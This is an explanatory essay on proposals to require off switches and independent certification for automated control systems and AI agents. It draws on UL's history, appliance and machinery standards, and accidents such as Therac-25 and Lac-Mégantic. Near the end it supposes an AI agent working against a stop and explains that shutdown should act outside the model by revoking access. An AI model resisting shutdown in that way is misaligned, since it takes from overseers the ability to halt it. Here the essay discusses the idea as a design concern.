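# Off Switches and Independent Certification for Autonomous Software: Should the Law Require Them?

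## What is being proposed, and for which software?

An automated control system is software that senses conditions and acts on machines, markets or other computers without a person approving each action. These systems hold aircraft on course, steer cars, run factory lines and trade shares, and the newest carry out long tasks on the internet. A fault in one can injure people, or lose a lot of money before anyone notices.

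One proposal for limiting that harm is for the law to treat automated control systems like household appliances. The owner of a toaster can switch it off, and a laboratory independent of the manufacturer has usually tested the design. The best known of these laboratories in the United States is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which has tested electrical goods since the 1890s. The proposal would require that a person be able to switch off an automated control system and that an independent laboratory test it before sale. The manufacturer and user would share responsibility for what the system does.

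### The argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Household appliances can burn, shock or otherwise injure people.
2. For that reason they have a switch, and someone other than the maker tests the design before sale.
3. Automated control systems can injure people too.
4. Products that pose similar dangers should meet similar safety rules.
5. The law should therefore require that a person can switch an automated control system off, and that an independent laboratory has tested it.
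6. The maker decides how the system works, and the user decides where and how to run it, so each should answer for the harm that comes from their own part.

Few people would dispute steps 1 and 3. Step 2 is roughly true, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. In *Cyber Underwriters Lab?* (2001), the security specialist Bruce Schneier recalls that electrical equipment without UL certification eventually became impossible to insure. On that account, much of the pressure to certify came from insurers, so someone could accept the whole comparison with appliances and still prefer to leave software to insurers too. Most of the disagreement, though, concerns step 4, because a control system can be as dangerous as an appliance but behave very differently when someone stops or tests it.

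The conclusion also combines three claims that people can and do hold separately. In *AI already too powerful*, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, makes a case for the off switch that doesn't depend on laboratory testing. He argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure, so the AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 would require the companies that build the most capable AI models to keep the technical ability to throttle them or shut them off. As Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, large AI developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2027 to examine whether they comply with the state's safety law. This is an audit of a company, which is looser than a test of a product before sale. A court can also divide the damages between a maker and a user whether or not the product had a switch or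 a certificate.

The claims can even conflict. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Fathom, an American AI safety non-profit, has asked state legislators to set up voluntary testing by outside panels and to grant some legal immunity to companies that prove they meet the standards. Certification would then reduce the maker's legal responsibility, whereas in the appliance argument the maker is supposed to accept both.

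### Switching off, overriding, stopping, recalling

In the broad sense, an off switch is any way for a person to shut down a system. The simplest example is unplugging a toaster.

Overriding software is different from switching it off. A driver who turns the steering wheel against a lane-keeping system replaces the software's command with their own, but the software may keep running. This distinction mattered on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose flight software could push the nose down by itself. Pulling up on the control stick did not disable that software. The crew had to use a separate switch to do that, and Government Executive (2019) reported that until they did, the nose would go down again after five seconds.

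The engineer's version of an off switch is the emergency stop, a single human action that overrides every other function to avert harm. The red button beside an escalator is an example. Anyone may press it without expertise or permission, as the law professor Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how the law has dealt with stopping machines.

A recall from the market is started by the maker or a public authority and affects every user at once, whereas whoever is near the machine controls the other three. A manufacturer recalling a faulty toaster depends on owners reading the notice, but a maker can withdraw software that runs on its own servers without users' cooperation. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from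 everyone. It had restored access by July 1.

Independent certification is a finding by a body other than the maker and the buyer that a product meets a stated standard. The UL mark on a toaster, for example, shows that it has been certified. Self-declaration is the maker's own statement that its product meets the standard, such as a line on the box of a phone charger that only the maker's engineers have tested. Both are common. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in *Conformance Testing*, treats the choice between accredited outside laboratories and self-declaration as one for buyers or regulators to make case by case.

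Some arrangements fall between the two. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate with no human driver supervising them. It requires a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company shows that it conforms through a self-audit and an independent assessment, but the assessor may be one of its own employees, and the company receives no certificate. In *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (Mobility Engineering Technology), Philip Koopman, who led the drafting, says that only "the people in the room" know when the assessor signs off.

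### A toaster and an automatic pilot

The comparison is reasonable up to a point. An airline buying an autopilot, like a family buying a toaster, gets a device that someone else designed and cannot judge how it works inside. In both cases, a bad design can hurt people who had no say in the purchase. Both devices also sit in one place with a control within reach.

A toaster leaves the factory finished, but the maker of an automatic pilot can revise its software for decades, and a certificate for last year's version is weak evidence about this year's. Schneier thought every update meant testing all over again. UL already faces this problem because many appliances now contain software. Its standard for such code, *Software in Programmable Components*, leaves the risks of remote updates and network attacks to other standards. UL Standards & Engagement, which writes UL's standards, limits it to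 embedded software with no network connection, which is close to the only kind that, like a toaster, is finished when it leaves the factory.

AI systems are harder to locate than aircraft, which complicates both testing them and shutting them off. A writer for Dataversity, commenting on UL's interest in testing AI, observed that the laboratory had traditionally examined discrete objects, whereas much of AI consists of server farms, stores of data and statistical tools. The AI systems that Perez discusses act through models, cloud services, tools and users under the control of different parties, so stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

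Switching a system off does not always make it safe. A toaster is harmless without power, but when an aircraft's autopilot disconnects, the pilot needs to know what it was doing and have time to take over. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can release what the operators were trying to contain. Engineers call the condition in which a stopped system no longer endangers anyone a safe state, and some systems are not in a safe state when powered down. Contrary to the argument's premise, these include some household devices, since a smoke alarm protects a family only while it is on.

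None of this defeats step 4, but it changes what a sensible law could require. The law would have to replace the duty to fit a switch with a duty to bring the system to a safe state. A certificate would have to name the version it covers and lapse when that version changes materially.

### Which systems are meant

The proposal concerns software that acts: flight controls, driving systems, industrial machine controllers, programs that place orders on financial markets, and AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with limited supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a company's files.

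Trading programs differ from the others in the group because the harm they cause is financial. The appliance comparison can extend to them, since UL has long tested products for how well they prevent loss as well as injury. It rates safes, for example, by how long a skilled burglar with given tools would need to break in.

The proposal does not cover software that only advises. A route planner that suggests a turn, or a program that recommends a trade and waits for a broker, does nothing if the person ignores it, so the person can already stop it by refusing. Perez describes a scale of autonomy, and the proposal covers every level above the lowest. Tools at the lowest level propose an action for a human to approve. Systems further up complete defined subtasks or hand back control when they meet something unexpected, and those at the highest level run continuously, subject only to a human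 override.

A product's label is a poor guide to whether the law would cover it. The computer scientist John McDermid, in the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019), remarked that Boeing may never have thought of the 737 MAX software as autonomous, yet the software made decisions about a possible stall without involving the pilots. UL Solutions (2026), the company that now carries out UL's commercial testing, describes an energy-management agent for data centres, made by Qcells, that forecasts demand and advises operators but also coordinates equipment on the site. Under the definition used here, the law would cover the coordinating but not the forecasting, a distinction that may be hard to apply to a single piece of code.

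### Where the idea came from

No single author stands behind the combined proposal. Its parts have separate histories, and the longest of them belongs to the laboratory.

The idea of an Underwriters Laboratories (UL) for software dates to at least 1991, when the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* called for a private, non-profit Information Security Foundation to write security principles for computer systems and evaluate products against them. The usual account, given for example in the Benton Institute's *Famed Security Researcher Mudge Leaves Google for White House Gig*, credits L0pht Heavy Industries, a group of hackers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with first suggesting it in 1999. Under the Council's proposal, vendors would pay for each evaluation, as they do at UL, and subscriptions would support the permanent staff. The foundation would focus on security at first but consider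 safety and reliability from the start, and its evaluations would eventually cover safety too. The Council thought existing test laboratories could not do this work, because judging whether a system deserves trust is much harder than checking hardware or conformity with a technical standard. It also noted a then-recent bill to ease the liability of vendors whose products federal agencies had evaluated, much like the bargain Fathom now offers AI companies. Later in the 1990s, UL reviewed a US Air Force laboratory's framework for certifying reusable software components, to see whether an outside test laboratory could apply it.

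L0pht's version was *Cyberspace Underwriters Laboratories*, by a member who signed as Tan (1999). Tan likened the security products of the day to the electrical inventions of the 1890s, because buyers did not understand them and could not check the sellers' claims. Aleph One (1999), who ran the security mailing list Bugtraq, recommended the piece there the next day. Tan wanted testers to treat every new version of a program as UL treats safes, giving hired experts a fixed time and a fixed set of tools. Tan also admired UL's practice of listing the firms that install burglar alarms and spot-checking their work, which puts part of the responsibility on whoever sets a product up. Tan saw obstacles in that a copied file is harder to notice than an emptied safe, and that businesses that quietly absorbed their losses had no insurer pressing them to buy tested products. Tan did not discuss off switches,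 and mentioned software that runs machines only in remarking that utilities were connecting their control systems to the internet.

Buyers liked the idea more than experts did. Berinato (2000), in *A UL-type seal for security?*, quoted a bank's security administrator who regretted buying an intrusion detector and wished it had carried such a seal. Schneier argued in the same article that UL deals with chance events, while security testers have to deal with intelligent opponents: "Lightning doesn't target your radio." In 2001 Schneier set out five objections. New attacks make a rating obsolete within months. Testing any sizeable program would cost millions and still guarantee nothing. Nobody can say what a score of nine out of ten means. Components that are secure on their own can fail in combination, and users misconfigure good products.

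Not all of these objections carry over to automated control. The argument about attackers is weaker for a flight computer that misreads a faulty sensor, because no opponent is searching for its weak points, but it applies fully to anything connected to a network. Complexity, combination and careless set-up are at least as much of a problem for control systems as for firewalls. The plan Jeffrey Voas set out in *Software Component Certification* (2001) might have eased some of these difficulties. Independent laboratories would give selected users software fitted with recording instruments, then compile statistics from real use as evidence.

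The L0pht idea returned in 2015, when Peiter Zatko, a former member known as Mudge, left Google to build what Zatko then described as a cyber underwriters' laboratory. The White House had asked Zatko to run such a body inside government, but Zatko refused, and thought a commercial one would have the wrong incentives (Knake, *Q&A With Peiter Zatko (aka Mudge)*). The resulting non-profit was modelled on the magazine *Consumer Reports* and scored programs so that people could compare, say, one browser with another (The Intercept, *A Famed Hacker Is Grading Thousands of Programs*, 2016). Its scores were closer to a nutrition label than to a certificate. Michael Daniel, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, also favoured a voluntary UL-style scheme for connected consumer goods, according to Dark Reading's *Underwriters Laboratories To Launch Cyber Security Certification Program*. UL itself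 soon began to certify the security of networked software, as CyberScoop reported in *UL now wants to be ubiquitous in cybersecurity*.

The demand for human control came from elsewhere, and accidents made it more urgent. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, McDermid argued in 2019 that if pilots ought to override a system, its designers must make sure they can. McDermid also argued that existing methods of assuring such software were at their limits, and called for a new governance framework but did not mention UL.

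Lawmakers have since revived the idea of laboratory certification, this time for AI. The nonprofit Fathom models its plan on UL's certification of light bulbs, and legislators in at least four states have introduced similar bills, according to Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation*. Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, which directs the state to designate independent organisations that can assess AI systems (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). CIO Dive reported in September 2026 that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it, along with a bill creating a register of AI auditors.

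UL has started to do voluntarily much of what the proposal would make compulsory. In March 2026 UL Solutions issued its first certificates for AI-based products, to the Qcells agent and to a platform that runs building equipment, after an evaluation that included their safeguards for human oversight. The evaluators used UL 3115, an "outline of investigation", which is a set of criteria that UL Solutions draws up for technologies that do not yet have an established UL standard.

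## How did independent testing of household appliances become the norm?

Fire insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories, the proposal's model. In 1893 Chicago held the World's Columbian Exposition, a world's fair with miles of new electrical wiring in buildings of jute and plaster. According to the laboratory's authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), the companies due to insure the fair considered refusing, because they remembered the fire that had destroyed much of the city in 1871 and nobody had wired buildings on this scale before. Their associations sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who was an inspector for Boston's fire insurers, and he inspected the wiring and the exhibits. The insurers then wrote the policies, partly because of his inspections.

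Merrill had earlier urged his employers in Boston to test electrical equipment before it reached the public, but they had refused. After the fair, manufacturers he had met there began asking how they could confirm that their products were safe. In 1894 he opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire patrol station. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, the laboratory had two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations. The first product he tested was an asbestos paper that its maker sold as fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill agreed that it was fireproof but rejected the claim that it was non-absorbent. In 1895 the laboratory completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

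Insurers had reason to pay for testing because city fires had repeatedly threatened them with bankruptcy, and they could not judge the risk from electrical goods without knowing which were dangerous. The laboratory sent its favourable reports to insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins. In 1906 it began issuing labels for individual products, backed by factory inspections, and by 1923 it was issuing 50 million labels a month.

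Insurers funded UL for a little over two decades. In 1917 UL separated its finances from the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, whose officers worried about lawsuits over UL's findings. From then on, manufacturers paid for the tests. They owed the fee whether the product passed or failed, and at that time about half failed. UL therefore earned no extra fee by passing a bad product, though it still depended on business from the firms whose products it tested.

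### From sample to mark

UL Solutions tests each product against a published safety standard for its type. UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE) has developed more than 1,700 standards and guidance documents, according to its *2025 Holiday Safety Guide* (2025). ULSE's committees include people from industry, government, universities and retail.

The maker sends in samples and technical information. Before testing begins, it must also agree to later factory inspections, according to UL Solutions' *Product Submittal Process FAQ*. Engineers examine how the product is built, including its materials and components, and run the tests in the standard. If the product fails, the maker receives a letter listing the unmet requirements and can modify the product and try again. If it passes, the engineers write a detailed description of the construction they approved.

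Inspectors then use that description to check the factory. UL Solutions' *FUStart* (2023), a guide for manufacturers, says that an inspector visits a new factory during the first production run, and no product may leave with the UL mark until the factory passes. Later visits are normally unannounced and, for electrical appliances, usually happen at least four times a year. According to UL, the inspector takes a product from the line at random and compares it with the approved construction. If the two differ, the maker must correct the affected products, remove the mark from them or scrap them. To keep the changed construction, the maker must submit it for evaluation.

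### A pan of oil on an electric range

Cooking is a leading cause of fires involving the products that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees. Most of these fires start when someone leaves a range unattended and the food overheats. The standard for electric ranges, UL 858, had no test for this until 2015.

To test a range, the tester centres a cast-iron pan of cooking oil on a coil element and runs the element at its highest setting for 30 minutes. According to ULSE's *Household Oven and Range Standards*, the range fails if the oil catches fire. A revision that took effect on 2 August 2026 sets the time at 15 minutes for induction elements, and the test now applies to most elements rated at 350 watts or more. Intertek, a testing company that competes with UL, told makers in its *Standards Update Notice* (2024) that it would withdraw any certification report not updated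 by that date. An unchanged product can therefore lose its certification when the standard changes.

Small choices made the test easy to repeat. In *Comments on November 21, 2014 Preliminary Review Topic* (2015), CPSC's engineers preferred ignition to a temperature limit as the criterion for failure, because a temperature probe is hard to hold at the same height in a thin layer of oil every time. They also thought a fixed limit might restrict designers. They endorsed canola oil an eighth of an inch deep, since deeper oil only takes longer to ignite, and suggested a cast-iron pan because it sits flat on the coil.

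UL 858 also requires that a single failure in the switching mechanism not leave a heating element on when the control is off, according to Intertek's *SUN*, another of the company's update notices. The standard makes a narrow exception for elements too cool to ignite cheesecloth.

### Is the mark compulsory?

No federal rule requires independent testing for most household appliances in the United States. In *Selling Electrical Products to the U.S. Market* (2020), from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), Andrew Trotta, head of the agency's electrical engineering division, says that CPSC requires outside certification only for electric toys. CPSC has about 500 staff and oversees 15,000 types of product, so it relies heavily on voluntary standards. Most manufacturers have their products certified anyway, because others can keep an uncertified product out of a building, workplace or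 shop.

Local officials are one source of pressure for independent testing. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. The City of Hagerstown's notice *Third-party certification of electrical equipment* says that the code requires approved equipment and that officials generally leave approval to a recognised laboratory. Electrical inspectors and fire marshals may have the final say, according to *Safety Meets Customization* (2025), an article by the testing company SGS. This pressure presumably matters more for a wired-in oven, which an inspector may see, than for a toaster that someone plugs in later.

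The rule is stricter in workplaces, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) accepts most electrical equipment only if a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory has certified it or otherwise found it safe (text reproduced in PASS National, 2014). To earn recognition, a laboratory must be competent to test the product, be independent of its makers and users, be able to check that later units still conform, and have procedures for complaints. OSHA audits each laboratory every year, and in 2008 it ended its recognition of Applied Research Laboratories (ISHN, *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory*, 2008). The workplace rule binds employers, not shops, but a maker that wants to sell the same kettle to offices and homes has to satisfy it.

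Many retailers refuse uncertified products. According to a leaflet on the website of the retailer Lowe's, a range that fails the oil test "cannot be sold in North America". No federal safety regulation imposes this ban, but the leaflet shows how binding a voluntary standard can become in practice. Online marketplaces are a weak point. In August 2025 Empower Brands recalled about 56,300 Remington hair dryers that lacked protection against electrocution in water. Sellers had offered them on the Amazon, Walmart and Target sites, according to Horwitz Law's *Remington Hair Dryers Recalled Over Electrocution and Injury Hazard* (2025).

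CPSC can use its power over recalls to turn a voluntary standard into something close to law. It can declare that a product without a particular safety feature is a "substantial product hazard", as *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011) did for hair dryers without immersion protection. The agency can then order the seller to repair or replace the product or refund the buyer, and the government must refuse imports of it. When CPSC proposed the hair dryer rule, it believed that more than 95% of the 23 million dryers sold each year already met the voluntary standards, according to In Compliance's *CPSC moves to reclassify hand-held hair dryers*.

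Insurers started the system of independent testing, and Schneier recalled that they once would not cover uncertified equipment. Trotta lists retailers, states, cities and OSHA among those who demand certification today, but not insurers.

A statute requiring certification of every automated control system before sale would therefore be stricter than the law on toasters. Supporters can reasonably answer that the practical result would be similar, since few large American retailers would stock an untested toaster. But appliance testing became the norm over a century, and standards were in place before most of the legal pressure began.

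### Europe's reliance on the maker's word

In the EU, makers of most electrical appliances can declare for themselves that their products qualify for the CE mark. They don't have to pay for outside tests, but they must keep a file of evidence for ten years after making the last unit. National authorities check products already on sale and can ban or recall them. If they suspect a fault, they can demand a report from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products. For equipment that poses greater danger, such as electrical gear for explosive atmospheres, EU law requires outside approval before sale.

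The two systems came into conflict when the European Commission asked the United States to accept self-declaration for low-risk electrical goods used at work. The Commission argued that accidents seldom come from faulty products and usually come from live wires and neglect, and that compulsory outside testing added cost without adding safety. OSHA refused and gave its reasons in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). Its main objection was that European authorities mostly act after a product has gone on sale and carry out few, if any, factory inspections.

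In that dispute, the Commission said that only one electrical product, a steam iron, had caused a fatal accident in the EU in ten years. It said an outside laboratory had tested the iron, but the maker had then changed it during production. OSHA doubted that there had been no other deaths. If the Commission's account of the iron is right, it supports both sides, because an independent test did not prevent the death but a factory inspection might have.

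Regulators from the United States, Canada and Mexico later tested phone and laptop chargers. Health Canada's *Consensus paper* reports that every uncertified USB charger failed several tests, and that those with only a CE mark did as badly as those with no mark. The regulators had sought out uncertified chargers after finding more accidents among them, so the results don't show how the average CE-marked product performs. Intertek (2023) concluded that the EU market was full of self-declared products that broke the rules. However, Intertek sells independent certification, and only 18% of the 2,117 EU product alerts it counted for 2022 concerned electric shock or fire.

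### Software inside the appliance

Appliance standards have covered software for decades, because a chip now does much of what a mechanical thermostat or switch used to do. UL 1998, the standard for embedded software without a network connection, applies only where a product's own standard refers to it. US rules for garage-door openers have referred to it, according to NIST's *Standard for Safety*. UL 1998 gives objectives and criteria but leaves the test method open, because software functions vary too much for one method (Underwriters Laboratories, 2004).

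A second standard, IEC 60730, grades control functions by how much safety depends on them. The table combines the requirements that Intertek (2026) describes with examples from *Functional Safety Solutions for Home Appliances (IEC/UL 60730)*, a guide by the chip maker Renesas.

| Class | What the control does | Example | Faults it must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Runs the product, but safety does not depend on it | Room thermostat | No functional safety evaluation |
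| B | Prevents fire, shock or injury | Washing-machine door lock | Any single fault |
| C | Prevents special hazards such as explosion | Automatic burner control | A first fault and a second one |

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2007) uses a simple test to choose between the upper two classes for software in a protective circuit. The software belongs in class B if its failure would be dangerous only when something else in the appliance had also failed, and in class C if its failure would be dangerous by itself.

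Class C exists for devices such as gas burner controls, which open the gas valve, light the burner and check for a flame. If the flame goes out and the valve stays open, gas can build up and explode. A class C design needs two channels, or one channel with an independent monitor, so that a single error cannot hold the valve open. Engineers work out what would happen if each component failed, then deliberately cause faults to check their predictions. They also expose the control to electromagnetic interference and review how the maker wrote, tested and tracked versions of the code. IEC's *Automatic electrical controls*, the standard for burner controls, adds requirements for flame detectors and endurance tests.

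Burner controls are relatively easy to certify because they have an obvious safe state, with the valve closed. The software doesn't have to work out how to keep the house warm after a fault. The IEC also tells laboratories to repeat the evaluation and tests when a software change could affect the results, so appliances already have certificates tied to a software version.

### Did the system make people safer?

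The best evidence comes from hair dryers. In the early 1980s, hand-held dryers electrocuted about 18 Americans a year, according to CPSC, mostly when the dryer fell or was pulled into a bath. CPSC and UL warned the public that a plugged-in dryer can electrify the water even when it is switched off. UL added requirements for immersion protection to its voluntary standard in 1987 and 1991. Dryers now have a plug that cuts the current when it detects water.

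*The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* (2012) compared death rates before and after those changes, from 1980 to 2007. The analysis adjusted for the number of dryers in use and for the spread of ground-fault circuit interrupters, household safety devices that could have prevented the same deaths. The requirements cut the death rate by an estimated 96.6% (95% confidence interval 90.8% to 98.8%) and prevented about 280 deaths.

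This is strong evidence for the design requirement but much weaker evidence for independent testing. Certification probably helped to put the protective plug on nearly every dryer, but the deaths might have fallen just as far if makers had added the plug and declared this themselves.

Comparing the United States with the EU does not settle the matter either. OSHA calculated that in 2005 electrical equipment caused 0.46 injuries per 100,000 private-sector workers in the United States and 0.87 in the EU, counting injuries that kept people off work for about three days or more. It acknowledged that the United States and the EU defined and collected their figures differently, and that neither figure counted injuries from products that broke the standards. Supporters and opponents of self-declaration both told OSHA that no American or European data could separate the safety record of independently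 approved equipment from that of other equipment.

The effect on fires is even harder to isolate. UL's authorised history credits the organisation with preventing "untold thousands" of injuries and deaths, but building codes, sprinklers and fire-resistant construction spread over the same period. UL contributed to all of these, so even an exact count of the fires prevented would not show how many the product mark prevented.

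### A checklist from the appliance case

Independent testing suited appliances because of four conditions, and an automated control system can be checked against each of them.

1. The design is stable. Inspectors can compare a toaster on the production line with the one the laboratory approved. For a control system, the equivalent is that the software in use is the version the laboratory tested, or differs from it only in ways that cannot affect safety.

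2. The hazards are known. Laboratories test for dangers that somebody has already recognised. Merrill was right that asbestos paper resisted fire, but the fibres later proved deadly to people who inhaled them. The standard for paper shredders changed only after CPSC noticed, in 2004, that the machines were injuring small children's hands. A new kind of control system may have no accident record to learn from.

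3. The tests are repeatable. Two laboratories with the same range, pan and oil should get the same result. A control system needs tests with an equally clear pass or fail, in conditions that resemble its actual use.

4. Someone other than the maker loses money when the product fails. Fire insurers had to pay for the damage, so they wanted accurate tests and not just a reassuring label. A control system needs an insurer, or a large buyer with similar losses at stake, that can refuse to cover or buy it when the evidence is poor.

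## What must an off switch do to make a machine safe?

A gas burner control makes a house safe by closing one valve. Most machines are harder to stop safely, because the stop itself can throw a load, drop a robot or release a tank's contents. Engineers have developed detailed rules for stopping factory machinery safely, and those rules are a reasonable starting point for a law on automated control systems.

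### One press, without having to think

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out how an emergency stop should work. It applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A single press must work at all times and override the machine's other functions, but it must not interfere with other protections, such as fire suppression or the means of freeing a trapped person.

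The machine must then ignore every start command until somebody deliberately resets the button, usually by twisting it or pulling it out. Resetting the button must not restart the machine, because a worker who reset it too early could start a pair of rollers while a colleague's hand was still between them.

Another ISO clause, which is harder to meet, requires that nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the button, so the designer has to work them out in advance. This means choosing how hard the machine brakes, in what order its parts shut down and which parts stay on. Some grinding machines, for example, hold the workpiece with an electromagnet. If the emergency stop cut power to the magnet while the wheel was still turning, the wheel could fling the workpiece across the room, so the magnet has to stay on.

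One button normally stops the whole machine. A designer may divide a production line into sections with separate buttons if stopping everything would create new hazards, but people must be able to tell which section each button stops.

ISO also forbids makers from using an emergency stop in place of other safeguards. Unlike a guard over a blade, which protects everyone automatically, a stop button helps only if someone notices the danger and presses it in time. A law that required only an off switch would therefore hold software to a lower safety standard than engineers already apply to machines such as bench saws.

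### Three ways of stopping

IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), divides stops into three categories. It covers the electrical equipment of machines that cannot be carried by hand while working. NFPA 79, the American standard for industrial machinery, uses the same categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. The definitions in the table are based on those of Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, and the machines listed are typical examples.

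| Category | What happens | A machine it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | A slow conveyor belt, which friction stops within moments |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and then the power goes off | A large lathe, which would spin for a long time if it coasted |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | A machine tool that must hold its position while an operator measures the work |

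A category 0 stop is the simplest, since it only has to break a circuit, but a machine without power may not stop under control. *Glossaries*, part of a manual for a robot arm, warns that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path and could hit something it would otherwise have missed. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to its path, and the power goes off after one second or once the arm is still.

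Category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies because the machine still has power and can move again if its controls fail. *Stop Category*, a reference page from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, reserves it for changes of operating mode. The pause button in an ordinary computer program resembles category 2, because the program stops acting but keeps its access to whatever it controls.

### Why the stop should not depend on the software

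If an off switch only sends a request to the control software, it may fail when the software does. Designers of emergency stops avoid this with a circuit whose current holds the main power contacts together while the machine runs. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, the contacts spring apart and the motor loses power. A cut wire has the same effect, so damage to the circuit stops the machine unnecessarily instead of disabling the button.

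The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, is the best-known case of designers giving up this kind of separation. The machine could treat a patient with a weak electron beam, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was safe only when the target was in its path. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, hardware interlocks blocked the beam if the parts were in the wrong position. The designers of the Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three of them.

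Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) reconstructs an accident at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, where an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and missed changes made during that time. The machine then fired the strong beam with no target in place. The Therac-20's software contained the same error, but that machine had independent interlocks, which the Therac-25 lacked. The interlocks blew a fuse, and the patient was unharmed. Accidents rarely allow such a direct comparison between a machine with independent protection and one without it.

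In Tyler, the Therac-25 paused treatment on its own and showed the message "Malfunction 54", but the operator could resume by pressing a single key. The operator pressed it, and the patient received a second overdose. The maker later added hardware protection that worked independently of the computer.

Chemical plants usually keep a separate safety layer. A safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, a controller and shutdown valves, brings the plant to a safe state when a reading such as pressure crosses a limit. Today that controller also runs software, which makes it a target. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, written to reprogram the safety controllers. If it had worked, the plant could have kept running normally with its last automatic protection disabled.

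Investigators found Triton only because it accidentally shut the plant down. According to FireEye, the security company that published the first account, the attackers had gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. A check inside the controllers then found a mismatch between their redundant processors and triggered a shutdown. The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed changes. Separate hardware therefore gave less protection than it appeared to, because an intruder could reach both the plant's network and the computer that programmed its safety system.

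### Safe states, from escalators to AI agents

Perez distinguishes four types of stop, which differ in what they leave behind. Their typical cases are the escalator, the process plant, the railway and the AI agent.

An escalator's safe state is to stand still, because riders can then use it as a staircase. For routine halts, operators can use a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually. The emergency button stops the steps at once and can make riders fall, a risk that is acceptable when someone's clothing is caught but not when a teenager presses the button for fun.

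An abrupt stop at a process plant can let a reaction run out of control, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. If they are too slow, the safety instrumented system does the same. Designers often choose valves that move to the safe position when they lose power, so that a fuel valve closes and a cooling valve opens. Under American law, a court that halts a dangerous workplace must still let in the people needed to shut the work down "in a safe and orderly manner".

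A stopped train is an obstacle for the next one. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 told the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, or to the nearest signal box, and place small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who heard one had to stop and, if no further signal followed, treat its absence as a danger signal. Crews can now clip a wire across the rails, so that the signalling system registers the track as occupied and turns the signals behind them to danger.

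Railways have also learned that delaying a stop may be safer. Perez explains that on current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where people can get out. This works only if passengers know that someone has heard them. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

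A safe state also has to last. In July 2013 the driver of an oil train parked it for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, a town in Quebec. The hand brakes could not hold the train without the air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the locomotive off, the air brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled downhill and derailed in the town. The explosions and fire killed 47 people.

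AI agents combine these difficulties. An agent may have scheduled tasks or sent instructions that other computers will carry out after it stops, so a clean stop has to deal with each of them. But Perez points out that an AI model only produces output. An ordinary program holds the passwords and sends the email or places the order. A person can stop that program by revoking its passwords, closing its accounts or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. This is the nearest equivalent to a factory's emergency circuit because it works outside the model, but it would still need protection from an agent that works against the stop.

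Real systems often fall under more than one type. For example, a warehouse robot that takes instructions from a remote server may need to stop its moving parts in a set order, and may also receive new commands over its network connection. A single legal definition of an off switch, based on the escalator button, would suit few of the systems the proposal covers.

### Machines that are dangerous when off

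An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands. Engineers therefore design its essential controls to be "fail-operational", meaning they keep working after a fault. In Airbus's modern airliners, computers turn the pilots' inputs into movements of control surfaces on the wings and tail. Each aircraft carries several of these computers and falls back to simpler modes of control if some of them fail. Pilots can disconnect the autopilot, but a switch that cut off all the flight controls would be dangerous. Regulators face the same limit when they ground a fleet. The order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in the United States in March 2019 let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing".

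A hospital ventilator breathes for a patient, so a button that stopped it instantly would create an emergency. Turning one off usually requires a second action to confirm, whereas ISO's stop takes a single press. If the ventilator fails, staff can keep the patient breathing by hand with a squeezable bag. A ventilator's safe state therefore depends on other equipment and a trained person within reach.

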